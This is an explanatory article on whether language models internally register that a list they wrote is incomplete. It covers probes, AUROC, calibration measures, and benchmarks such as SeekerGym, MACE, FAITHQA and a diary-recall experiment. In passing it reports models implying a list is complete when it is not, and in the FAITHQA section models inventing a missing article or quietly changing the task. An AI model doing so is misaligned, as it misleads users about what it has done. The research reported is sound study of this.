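# Whether language models internally register that their answers are incomplete

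## What it would mean for a model to register a gap in its answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to search contracts, summarise files and carry out long tasks, and the models sometimes leave out part of what was requested. An answer is incomplete if it leaves out something requested, whether or not the rest is correct. An incomplete answer misleads when it also has implied completeness, meaning wording or form that leads a reader to think nothing requested is missing.

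For example, a tenant might upload a commercial lease with twelve termination clauses and ask a model to list them all. If the model quotes nine of them correctly and then writes "These are the termination clauses," the answer's coverage, meaning the share of the requested items that it contains, is 75%, but its last sentence implies that the list is complete.

The model may have omitted the three clauses for different reasons. One is in a schedule near the end of the lease. Its text was in the prompt, but the model did not retrieve it. Another belongs to a set of standard terms that the lease adopts by name without reprinting them. Those terms were in the training data, but the model did not recall this one. The third is in a deed of variation, a later amendment that the tenant uploaded as a separate file. The model never opened that file, so it left part of the task undone.

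These causes limit what any internal trace of the gap could contain. The model has processed the text of the schedule but only the name of the standard terms, so anything more it represents about those terms must come from training. It has seen at most the amendment's file name, so it could not internally represent what that clause provides, though it might still represent that a file remains unopened.

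### How a model writes an answer and ends it

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describe the usual way to build that vocabulary. The method starts with single characters, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol, and repeats. For example, replacing ab with d shortens abcababc to dcddc. For English, this produces tens of thousands of tokens, and most common words become single tokens. The model then assigns each token a list of numbers and does all further computation on such lists.

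That work passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the list it receives for a token. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, while a second component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each token's list separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as a running sum:

state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

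A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. A long lease therefore produces many hidden states, and so does the answer as the model writes it.

After the top layer, the model turns the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special stop token or the text reaches a length limit. Software can record which of these happened. Anthropic's developer page *Stop reasons and fallback* gives the label "end_turn" to an answer that ended naturally and advises treating one that filled the model's context window as truncated. The nine-clause answer would get the "end_turn" label. No step in this procedure compares the list with the lease. If anything inside the model marks the shortfall, an obvious place for it to matter is just before the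 stop token, because the probability of stopping there affects whether a tenth clause follows.

### Reading a property off hidden states

Hidden states have no labels, so researchers interpret them with a second, much smaller program called a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines the method as saving a model's internal representations and then training a classifier to predict some property from them. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. A higher total means the property is more likely to be present. The weights form a direction, and the probe measures how far a hidden state extends along it.

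In the lease example, an experimenter would collect several hundred leases whose termination clauses a lawyer has counted, have the model answer the tenant's request for each, and save one hidden state per answer. The experimenter would then label each state "incomplete" or "complete", fit the probe's weights on some of the leases, and test the probe on the rest.

*LARFT* (2026), which concerns instructions about length, separates a reading at the first generated token from a reading at the last one. The choice of token matters because, before the model writes a list, a hidden state can encode at most a prediction that the list will fall short. It can record an actual shortfall only near the end of the list.

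Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's *Classification* explains that this is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5. Albert Einstein College of Medicine teaches the calculation as a count of pairs. Suppose the probe gives three incomplete answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two complete answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair an incomplete answer with a complete one. The incomplete answer scores higher in five of them (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

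The figure depends only on the order of the scores and does not provide a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.65, this probe flags two of the three incomplete answers and no complete ones. With a cutoff of 0.3, it flags all three incomplete answers but also one complete answer.

### Four things a signal might be about

A probe finds whatever its labels describe, and four kinds of label are easy to confuse here.

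A signal may encode where the omitted item is. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) train probes to predict the position of the one relevant document among many. In the lease, such a signal would point to the schedule near the end. It could do so whether or not the answer listed the clause there. Lu and colleagues caution that encoding a location is distinct from being able to cite from it.

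It may instead concern whether the answer is probably wrong. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trains its probe on labels that record whether a program passed its tests. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, also concerns error. All nine clauses in the tenant's answer are quoted correctly, so whether the answer counts as wrong depends on the grader. A strict grader would fail it for the three missing clauses, and a probe trained on that grader's marks would mix omissions with misquotations.

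A third possibility is that the input lacks information needed for the answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a sentence as reporting such a gap only if it states that required data, rules or evidence are absent, or that some value is unknown. The uploaded lease lacks the wording of the standard terms. A model could register that the wording is missing, recall it from training and still list all twelve clauses.

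An incompleteness signal is an internal state indicating that a particular answer leaves out something requested, so it depends on both the request and what the model has written. It need not identify the missing item; "a file remains unopened" would be enough. An accurate signal would switch off once the model added the last clause. The table shows what perfectly accurate signals of each kind would register for three answers to the tenant.

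| Answer | Location of an omitted clause | Answer probably wrong | Input lacks something needed | Answer leaves something out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine clauses, all correct | Yes, for the clause in the schedule | Depends on the grader | Yes, the standard terms | Yes |
| Twelve clauses, one notice period misquoted | No omitted clause | Yes | Yes, the standard terms | No |
| Twelve clauses, all correct | No omitted clause | No | Yes, the standard terms | No |

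An estimate of how much text is still to come is closely related but belongs in none of these columns. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) train probes to predict the number of tokens remaining before the stop token. At the stop token that number is zero by definition, whether the model has written nine clauses or twelve. It measures how much the model is going to write, regardless of what the tenant asked for.

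### Readable, used and reportable

A signal with the right content can be present in weaker or stronger senses. It is readable if an observer can decode it, used if it affects what the model does, and reportable if the model can state it. A separate question is whether any of these amounts to belief or makes an omission intentional.

The first two grades follow Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a philosophical paper that gives three criteria for saying that a system's activity represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the activity must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

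A probe provides evidence that a signal is readable if it succeeds on unseen leases and simpler explanations don't account for its success. The most likely simpler explanation is prompt length. A longer lease has more clauses to miss, so a probe could score well just by detecting length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* controls for this by subtracting the part of each hidden state that prompt length predicts and reporting how well length performs alone. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which the experimenter retrains the probe on randomly assigned labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its original success may reflect its own capacity to fit patterns.

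A stricter test could have the model answer the same request about the same lease many times, giving some complete lists and some incomplete ones, so that differences between leases can't explain differences between the two groups. Complete lists would still be longer, so the test also needs leases with different numbers of clauses to list, where nine clauses would be complete for one lease and incomplete for another.

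Gaps pose a difficulty of their own, because a probe can detect a shortfall that the model never computes. Suppose a hidden state represents the number of clauses in the lease along one direction and the number listed so far along another. A linear probe can subtract one from the other even if the model never compares them. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that an observer can compute from a state from a property that the state encodes. They raise this as a warning about complex probes, but even a linear probe can compute the difference between two counts.

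Showing that a signal is used takes intervention. As Belinkov stresses, researchers train the probe after the model and apart from it, so the probe's success does not show that the model draws on the same information. One test removes the signal. If h is the hidden state and w the probe's direction, the experimenter replaces h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which leaves nothing along w, and lets the model continue. If the signal had been holding back the stop token or prompting a caveat, the model should now stop sooner or drop the caveat. An unchanged answer settles little, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

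Activation patching tests the opposite direction by copying hidden states from one run into another to see which of them change the output. The experimenter copies the component of the hidden state along w from just before the end of a nine-clause list into a run that has listed all twelve clauses. If the model then looks for a thirteenth clause, or adds that there may be others, the copied state affects its behaviour. This result would also meet Harding's requirement that the state can be wrong, because the state would mark a gap in a complete answer and the model would act on it.

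Pushing hidden states along the direction is weaker evidence. Merzouk and colleagues note of their own length probe that such steering shows a direction can control the output, but not whether the model uses it when left undisturbed. Even a model that uses the signal might not report the gap, since the signal could affect how the model words its ninth clause without affecting the sentence that follows.

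A probe can detect a signal inside a model even if that signal never reaches the answer. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that a probe learns its direction from labels, while a model's choice between two answers depends on the fixed difference between their rows of output weights. The probe can therefore read information along some other direction that doesn't appear in the text.

The tenant might ask, "Is that all of them?" The reply "There may be other clauses" would be true but only weak evidence that the signal is reportable. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a phrase like "I am uncertain" may only repeat how people and earlier systems write in similar situations. A model that adds the same caveat to every list would be right about this lease even if it had not registered a gap.

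*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a genuine report of an internal state. Three of them are that the report is accurate, that it depends on the state it describes, and that this influence runs inside the model rather than through text the model has already written. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) restates the second condition as a requirement that changing the state would change the report. In the lease example, removing the incompleteness signal should change the model's answer from "three are missing" to "that is all of them". If the model instead answers the tenant by rereading the lease and counting to twelve, the check is useful, but the model has not reported a state it held when it stopped at nine.

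Lindsey's remaining condition, the hardest to test, is that the report must come from a representation of the state, not from an impulse put directly into words. A state that only makes "there may be others" a likely next phrase would not meet this condition.

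## What models say about their own completeness

A straightforward way to look for an incompleteness signal is to ask the model whether its answer is complete. If the model can report the signal, it should give a tenant a lower probability that its list is complete when it has listed nine clauses than when it has listed all twelve. Researchers have asked models for such estimates for years, but mostly about whether an answer is correct.

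### How to score stated confidence

*CALIBER* (2026), which concerns the confidence that models state before and after reasoning, writes calibration as the condition

Pr(answer correct | confidence = p) = p

Of all the answers that a calibrated model gives 80% confidence, four in five are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gaps:

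ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in bin b − share correct in bin b|

Here n is the number of answers and n_b the number in bin b. The Brier score does without bins. It takes the squared distance between the confidence p_i in each answer and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model quotes 100 clauses and gives each quotation 95% confidence. If 95 are accurate, the ECE is 0 and the Brier score is 0.0475. If only 80 are accurate, they rise to 0.15 and 0.1825. The AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, because every quotation received the same confidence, which therefore can't distinguish accurate quotations from inaccurate ones. For this reason, *CALIBER* reports AUROC alongside the other two measures.

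### Where calibration stands in 2026

The early landmark is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the early papers showing that models can express calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately. Researchers still use its method, in which the model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is true or false. The probability it gives to "true" serves as its confidence.

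ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some questions called for spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word from a well-known book, or for a fact that the model had no way to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model gave an answer and a probability that it was right. Guessing at random and claiming 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875.

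Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were the best calibrated, both scoring 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but small model, scored 0.367. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly better calibrated on the unrounded scores. On the unknowable questions, models tended to give themselves a 25% chance of being right, even though they guessed right more often than that.

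These figures cover short questions with one right answer, and the developers have since released newer models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also caution that a stated probability may partly reflect how a model follows the prompt rather than its underlying uncertainty.

A model's confidence also depends on whose answer it is judging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, and that their confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user offered the answer and as high as 60% when the model did. The same bias could affect judgements of completeness. An experimenter could test for it by showing the model its nine-clause list twice, once as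 its own reply and once as the tenant's draft, and asking each time whether anything is missing.

### Why confidence in the items leaves the list open

Suppose a lease has twelve termination clauses, and a model that is perfectly calibrated on correctness lists nine, with 95% confidence in each. The expected number of correct clauses is 9 × 0.95, or 8.55. If errors are independent, the chance that all nine are correct is 0.95 to the ninth power, about 63%. Both figures would be the same if the lease had nine termination clauses or fifty, because the model assigns confidence only to the clauses it lists.

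*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) states the general rule that calibration error makes sense only if the confidence and the correctness concern the same proposition. "This is a termination clause" and "these are all the termination clauses" are different propositions.

The same paper shows how easily a model's confidence figure can refer to the wrong thing. Its prompt instructed models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they had given no substantive answer. Across fourteen models, the share of such cases in which the model reported 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6%, with a median of 35.6%. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet mostly gave figures such as 0.95 to 0.98, which plausibly expressed confidence in the decision not to answer. Similarly, if a tenant asks "How confident are you in this list?" and gets the answer "95%", the figure may describe the quotations,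 the reading of the lease or the completeness of the list.

Checking the nine clauses by hand would not help either. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) studies AI agents that pass selected items to a human assessor, who judges only those items. It proves that the assessor's verdicts establish how many of the passed items are relevant, but put only a lower bound on recall (coverage). Agreement among agents, however many there are, does not show that they are right.

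A record of which agent found which item gives an upper bound on recall, the share of relevant items found, provided that the agents' finds are not negatively correlated. Suppose run A lists nine clauses, run B lists eight, and six appear in both. Run A found six of run B's eight, which suggests that it finds about 75% of the relevant clauses. If both runs tend to find the same easy clauses, the true share is lower. Chang and Zhang show that, without assumptions about the agents, recall can be determined only by judging items the agents left out, though a random sample of these is enough. For the lease, a lawyer would have to read some of the provisions that the model left off its list.

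### Calibration on coverage

A measure that fits the tenant's question needs a different outcome variable. Coverage calibration, as it might be called, concerns the lists that a model calls exhaustive with probability p, and the share of them that are exhaustive:

Pr(list exhaustive | model calls it exhaustive with probability p) = p

ECE and the Brier score also apply to completeness if y_i is 1 for an exhaustive list and 0 for any other. Suppose a model lists the termination clauses of 100 leases and says each time that it is 90% sure the list is exhaustive. If only 60 of the lists are exhaustive, the ECE is 0.30. The model could reduce that to zero by claiming 60% every time, but the tenant would still not know which lists are incomplete. Evidence for an incompleteness signal therefore also needs an AUROC well above 0.5 and the same control for lease length that a probe needs.

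In a related measure, the model estimates what fraction of the requested items it has, and the experimenter compares the estimate with the true fraction. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *SeekerGym*. Each task uses one of 120 Wikipedia articles or 80 surveys of machine-learning research. An agent sees only the document's abstract and sends search queries to retrieve the remaining passages. A Wikipedia article has about 46 of these on average. The best results without privileged information were 42.5% of passages for Wikipedia and 29.2% for the surveys.

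To test self-assessment separately, Kim and colleagues gave six models the same sets of retrieved passages and prompted them to estimate what fraction of the total each set contained. They scored the estimates with R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for always guessing the average fraction, and negative for anything worse. Four of the six models had negative scores on both collections. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worst, at −1.55 on Wikipedia, and often called a set nearly complete when it held very little of the total. GPT-4o-mini rarely judged a set nearly complete, even when almost nothing was left to find. Only OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored above zero, at 0.43 and 0.08. All six models overestimated when the true fraction was close to zero.

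Kim and colleagues then calculated the margin each estimate would need for its range to contain the true fraction 90% of the time. For gpt-oss-120b on Wikipedia, the margin was 38 percentage points either way, so an estimate of 60% would mean between 22% and 98%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it was 74 points, which rules out very little.

The test comes close to coverage calibration but differs from the tenant's case in several ways. The models judged passages that the experimenters had selected, rather than lists the models had written. They also had to estimate the size of a document they could not see, whereas the tenant's model has most of the lease in its prompt. A model could estimate fairly well without registering a particular gap, by knowing how much Wikipedia usually says about such a topic. The six models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Even so, the results give no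 reason to assume that a model that states sensible confidence in its facts can also tell how much it is missing.

In another condition, Kim and colleagues gave the searching agents the article's full outline, with a placeholder for each passage that was still missing. The share that Qwen3-235B retrieved rose from 41.0% to 57.6%, and gpt-oss-120b's share rose from 38.5% to 52.8%. Models can evidently act on gaps marked for them in the text, but the outline also told them what the article was about, so the gain may not come only from knowing that something was missing.

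In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) fine-tune models so that their confidence before answering matches their chance of answering correctly from the available evidence, and changes when that evidence changes. They target correctness, but the same training could target completeness if a list counted as correct only when it was exhaustive. Removing the lease's amendment file should then lower the model's confidence, because no list drawn from the remaining files could be complete.

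Agents that search for exhaustive lists implicitly judge how complete their list is whenever they stop. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, describes deciding when to stop as perhaps the most critical skill they require. According to Kim and colleagues, the benchmark scores the precision and recall of the final list. These scores measure how complete the list is, but not how complete the agent judged it to be.

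### Questions with several correct answers

Two studies from 2026 include questions with more than one correct answer, and their titles and vocabulary could suggest that they measure confidence in completeness. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions from six domains, including awards, political offices and rivers. Each question has one, two, four or six correct answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a given award between two years, and widening the range adds correct answers without changing the kind of knowledge involved. Ten experts checked the underlying facts and filled in incomplete entries to make the answer key exhaustive.

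The study compares 15 ways of estimating confidence. One popular method samples many responses to the same question and treats agreement among them as confidence. Wang and colleagues use headache pills to illustrate how this method can fail when a question has several correct answers. When a model is asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, 18 of 20 samples correctly give acetaminophen, so the estimated confidence is 0.9. When it is asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache, 18 samples are again correct, but six give acetaminophen and twelve give ibuprofen. The estimated confidence in acetaminophen falls to 0.3, although the model is as accurate as before.

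The benchmark shows the same effect at scale. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B, all in percent.

| Number of correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Confidence from agreement among samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from judging its own answer true or false | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Confidence stated in words | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

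When questions have more correct answers, the model is right more often, but every estimate of its confidence falls. Agreement among sampled responses drops most, because the samples spread over more valid answers. The drop is steeper for the 70-billion-parameter model (15.4 points) than for its 8-billion-parameter relative (5.6 points), which Wang and colleagues attribute to the larger model knowing more of the answers. The model's stated confidence barely changes, but it was already almost twice the accuracy on questions with one answer. To correct for the drop, Wang and colleagues add up the probabilities of the sampled responses instead of looking for a single dominant answer. On the full mixture of questions, this gives an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement and 0.558 for stated confidence.

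MACE does not measure a model's confidence that a list is complete. Each question asks for only one answer, so naming one prizewinner out of six is a complete response. However, an observer can use its samples to count how many different answers a model gives substantial probability. If that count exceeded the length of a list the model had written, that would be evidence that the model knew an item it had omitted. It would not show whether anything in the model registered that the list was incomplete.

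Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, come closer by training a model to write lists. Their model, based on Qwen3-8B, gives three different answers to each question and a confidence for each. The training reward is the number of correct answers minus a Brier penalty:

reward = Σ y_i − (1/3) Σ (q_i − y_i)²

Here q_i is the stated confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if that answer is among the valid ones. The first term rewards finding valid answers, and the second rewards accurate confidences. On a set of medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, the ECE of the individual confidences was 0.04, compared with 0.10 for a model whose reward left out the second term. On programming problems, the ECE fell from 0.51 to 0.33.

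The study also reports a "set ECE", which sounds like coverage calibration but concerns whether at least one of the three answers is correct. For questions with several valid answers, the confidence in the set is

q_set = 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)(1 − q_3)

If a model named three of the lease's twelve clauses with 95% confidence in each, q_set would be 99.99%, even though the list would contain only a quarter of the clauses the tenant requested. Coverage, as Puri and colleagues use the term, likewise counts the correct answers among those given, not the share of all valid answers that the model found.

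The models' confidence figures do bear on completeness when a question has exactly one right answer. The confidences in the three candidates should then add up to the chance that the right answer is among them, and the remainder, up to 100%, is the chance that it is missing. Puri and colleagues created such questions by removing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer a trivia question. The right answer then appeared among the model's three candidates less than 30% of the time, so a calibrated model would usually have left a large remainder. Instead, the model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, and the set ECE was 0.44. Like the sentence "These are the termination clauses", the figures implied that nothing was missing. The model still did this after training, although the penalty used in training discouraged it.

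### Judging whether it can answer

A model might also register its limits in a coarser way, as a yes or no about whether it can handle a question at all. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, include a test of this among 15 tasks meant to measure cognitive abilities in 18 models. The knowledge-boundary task uses 453 expert-level questions. A model first answers a question. Then, in a separate conversation that does not show its earlier answer, it sees the question again and says whether it thinks it can solve it. Its score is

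(right answers with "yes" + wrong answers with "no") / all answers

Li, Xu and colleagues also compared the models with people, and the knowledge-boundary task was the only self-awareness task they kept for that comparison. On the full version of the task, the models' self-awareness scores ranged from 23.6 for Claude 3 Haiku to 65.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. GPT-5 Thinking scored 56.3.

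These scores are hard to interpret. The benchmark puts chance at 20.2, but a model that always said "no" would score exactly its error rate. On questions this hard, a weak model that did this could outscore a strong one without distinguishing between questions at all. It would be more informative to compare each model's score with what it would get by always saying "yes" or always saying "no".

The task also doesn't test whether models recognize incomplete answers. Every question has a single answer, and without seeing what it wrote, the model says whether it can solve the question. The task could at best show that a model predicts its answer will fail. In another AwarenessBench task, the model solves a problem padded with irrelevant conditions, then must list all the conditions it used and no others. Leaving one out lowers the score, but the model never has to say whether its list is complete.

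### Admitting an unmet condition

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) introduces FAITHQA, a benchmark of 20,068 queries for studying answers that drop or misread part of a request. The omission part contains 3,000 factual questions and 2,000 requests for stories or poems, each with several conditions to satisfy. "Omission" means neglecting a condition, so a list of the right length can still count as an omission if an item on it breaks a rule. Hao and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on samples of 150 questions per category. On the factual questions, the share of responses that met every condition ranged from 20% for Mistral 7B to 57% for Llama 3 70B, with GPT-4o at 49%.

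In discussing the failures, the researchers write that "LLMs know when they are omitting." They report that models often acknowledge that a response may not fully satisfy the request but give it anyway, especially when the unsuitable answer is famous. They suggest that instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, may be responsible because it encourages models to explain their reasoning.

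The appendix supports this with two examples from GPT-4o. When asked for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal, GPT-4o listed Ferdinand Magellan first, adding that he was from Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. When asked for traditional festivals celebrated only in England, it offered Midsummer while mentioning that the festival is widely celebrated in Scandinavia and the Baltic states.

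That is weak evidence about what models know. Hao and colleagues do not report how many failed responses contained such an admission, how they identified those responses, or how often models attach similar remarks to answers that meet every condition. They also did not test any reasoning models.

GPT-4o wrote Magellan's name before it mentioned Portugal. Once the name was in the text, a remark about his origin was a likely continuation anyway, and the model could produce it from its own output. The admission therefore does not show that anything in the model marked Magellan as unsuitable when it chose him. Showing that would require a probe or an intervention applied before the name appears.

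The other half of FAITHQA gave different results. Hao and colleagues removed a text that the request depended on, such as one of three articles to be compared, and counted a response as successful if the model noticed the absence. Across tasks and models, between 4% and 29% of responses were free of errors. Models often invented the missing text or, without saying so, changed the task to one they could do with the texts that were left. Sometimes they said the article they were describing was hypothetical and carried on. In the other cases, the models may have registered the absence, but their answers did not show it.

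Even strong evidence that models often admit unmet conditions would bear only indirectly on the nine-clause list. GPT-4o's remark about Portugal lets the reader notice the problem, but the tenant's answer contains no such remark. Neither admissions in other answers nor the lack of one in this answer can show whether the model internally registered that the list was incomplete.

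## Experiments on what models know but fail to recall

The tenant's list lacks a standard clause that the model could supply only from memory. The model may never have stored the clause, may have stored it but failed to retrieve it, or may have retrieved it and stopped writing anyway. The tenant sees the same nine clauses in every case, but researchers can tell some of the cases apart by controlling what a model has learned or by cueing the same fact in several ways.

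### The diary experiment

To control what their models knew, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, invented diary entries that could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. Each fictional diarist had between one and eight entries. An entry had a title such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1", followed by one to eight lines such as "Time: Morning" or "Weather: Rain".

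The researchers then trained existing models further on the entries, with each entry as a separate document. For 90% of the diarists, the training data also included a worked example: an instruction to recall all of that person's entries in order, followed by the full correct answer. For the other 10%, the models saw the entries but no worked example. The final test used half of these diarists. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no errors.

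Each dataset had twice as many diarists as the one before, from 1,000 up to 64,000, and the largest contained 288,000 entries. The models came from the OPT (Meta), Pythia (EleutherAI) and Flan-T5 (Google) families and had between 7 million and about 3 billion parameters.

With 8,000 diarists, the small OPT and Pythia models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, sometimes stopping early and sometimes inventing extra ones. The larger ones recalled the right number. Flan-T5 models of every size did poorly on that dataset, and the larger ones improved only with 32,000 diarists. On that larger dataset, an OPT model with 125 million parameters answered 91.9% of the test questions perfectly, compared with 13.1% for the smallest Flan-T5. A model that always recalled the same number of entries could be right for at most 12.5% of diarists.

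The models had trouble mainly with gathering entries they had learned separately, not with memorising the text. When Prato and colleagues merged each diarist's entries into a single training document, every model did much better, and Flan-T5 became almost perfect.

No training document gives the number of entries a test diarist wrote, so if a model correctly stops after five entries for one diarist and two for another, something it has stored must differ between them. Prato and colleagues conclude that such a model knows how much it knows about each diarist.

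A model may not need to represent the total number of entries to stop at the right point. It could write Tom's fifth diary entry, find that nothing it has stored fits the title "Tom's Diary Entry 6", and stop. Its answer would have the right length even if no hidden state represented the number five. The numbered titles make this strategy easier than it would be for clauses scattered through a set of standard terms.

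A follow-up test gave OPT and Pythia models the beginning of an answer with an entry missing. Given the first and third entries, the models continued with the fourth, the fifth and so on, and never added the second. Given only the second entry, they continued with the third. They did not acknowledge the missing entries in anything they wrote.

This does not show that the models failed to register the gap. The instruction asked for the entries in order, and the worked examples had no gaps, so none of them showed an answer that went back or mentioned an omission. The researchers also measured only outputs. A probe on the hidden states might have distinguished answers with a gap from those without one.

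The main result is also limited because the worked examples taught the models this one task, including when to stop, and because the models are small and date from 2022 and 2023. The smallest Pythia model scored higher when trained from random weights (45.5%) than from its pre-trained weights (21.6%), so the result depends heavily on how a model was prepared. Prato and colleagues say a better test would put the entries into the original training data of a much larger model.

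More importantly, a model that stops in the right place has left nothing out. A small model that recalls three of five entries is the case comparable to the tenant's nine clauses, and for that case the experiment records only that the model stopped.

### Facts that models store but do not recall

When a model gets a fact wrong, it may lack the fact or merely fail to reach it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate the two cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. They tested 13 models, sampled eight responses to each question, and gave each question the grade

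g = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

By their definition, a model encodes a fact if g exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the original context. In one task, the model reads the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears and continues it. In the other, it reads the same passage with a question in place of the last sentence. A model knows a fact if g exceeds 0.5 on all four questions asked without the passage. Two follow the order of the original text ("Where did Oasis play its first gig?") and two reverse it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

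The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when answering directly, and still failed on 11–12% when they produced intermediate reasoning first.

The definitions create only part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once, but it doesn't count as known if the model fails once in four. On questions in the original direction, GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded, compared with 74% on reversed questions.

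Models had the most trouble recalling rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% and 84.6% respectively. On multiple-choice questions, however, where the answer was among the options, models generally handled reversed questions at least as well as direct ones. Similarly, a model might recognise the clause from the standard terms when shown it, or recite it after reading the clause before it, but still omit it when the tenant asks for a list.

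In models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models had failed to recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they did not encode. This suggests that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. Calderon and colleagues note that a model that thinks only when necessary would have to recognise when direct recall is insufficient. Their experiment does not test whether models can do this, because the researchers switched thinking on or off for every question.

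Further training can also help models recall facts they already store. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for correct answers given without any reasoning. They removed from the test every fact that also appeared in the training questions. On three of four question sets, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points on average.

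The gains depended on how often the right answer had appeared in 128 samples taken before training. Among questions a model had failed, training fixed about 84% of those where the right answer had appeared at least 65 times, and 6–13% of those where it had never appeared. Some of the fixes in the second group may be lucky guesses. But given 256 attempts, the models could usually reach the same facts without the extra training, so the training seems mainly to have made them more likely to give answers they could already produce.

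### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, score each one using information from the model, and calculate

K = share of (correct, incorrect) pairs in which the correct answer scores higher

External scores include the probability that the model generates the answer and the probability that it outputs "True" when prompted to check it. For an internal score, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

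One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B had two correct candidate answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones. The model gave "BMW" a 76% probability, "Volvo" about 1%, and "Volvo Buses" almost none. Of the eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher probability in three, so K was 0.375. The probe scored both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, for a K of 1, though the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

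The full study tested three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions. Internal K was higher than the best external K by 40% on average, by 57% for Gemma and by 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The share was 7.2% under a stricter count, which required that no correct answer appear in any wording and that the model give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

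Counting the different answers in a model's samples would therefore miss some items the model knows but omits. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better prompt might get the model to produce some of them.

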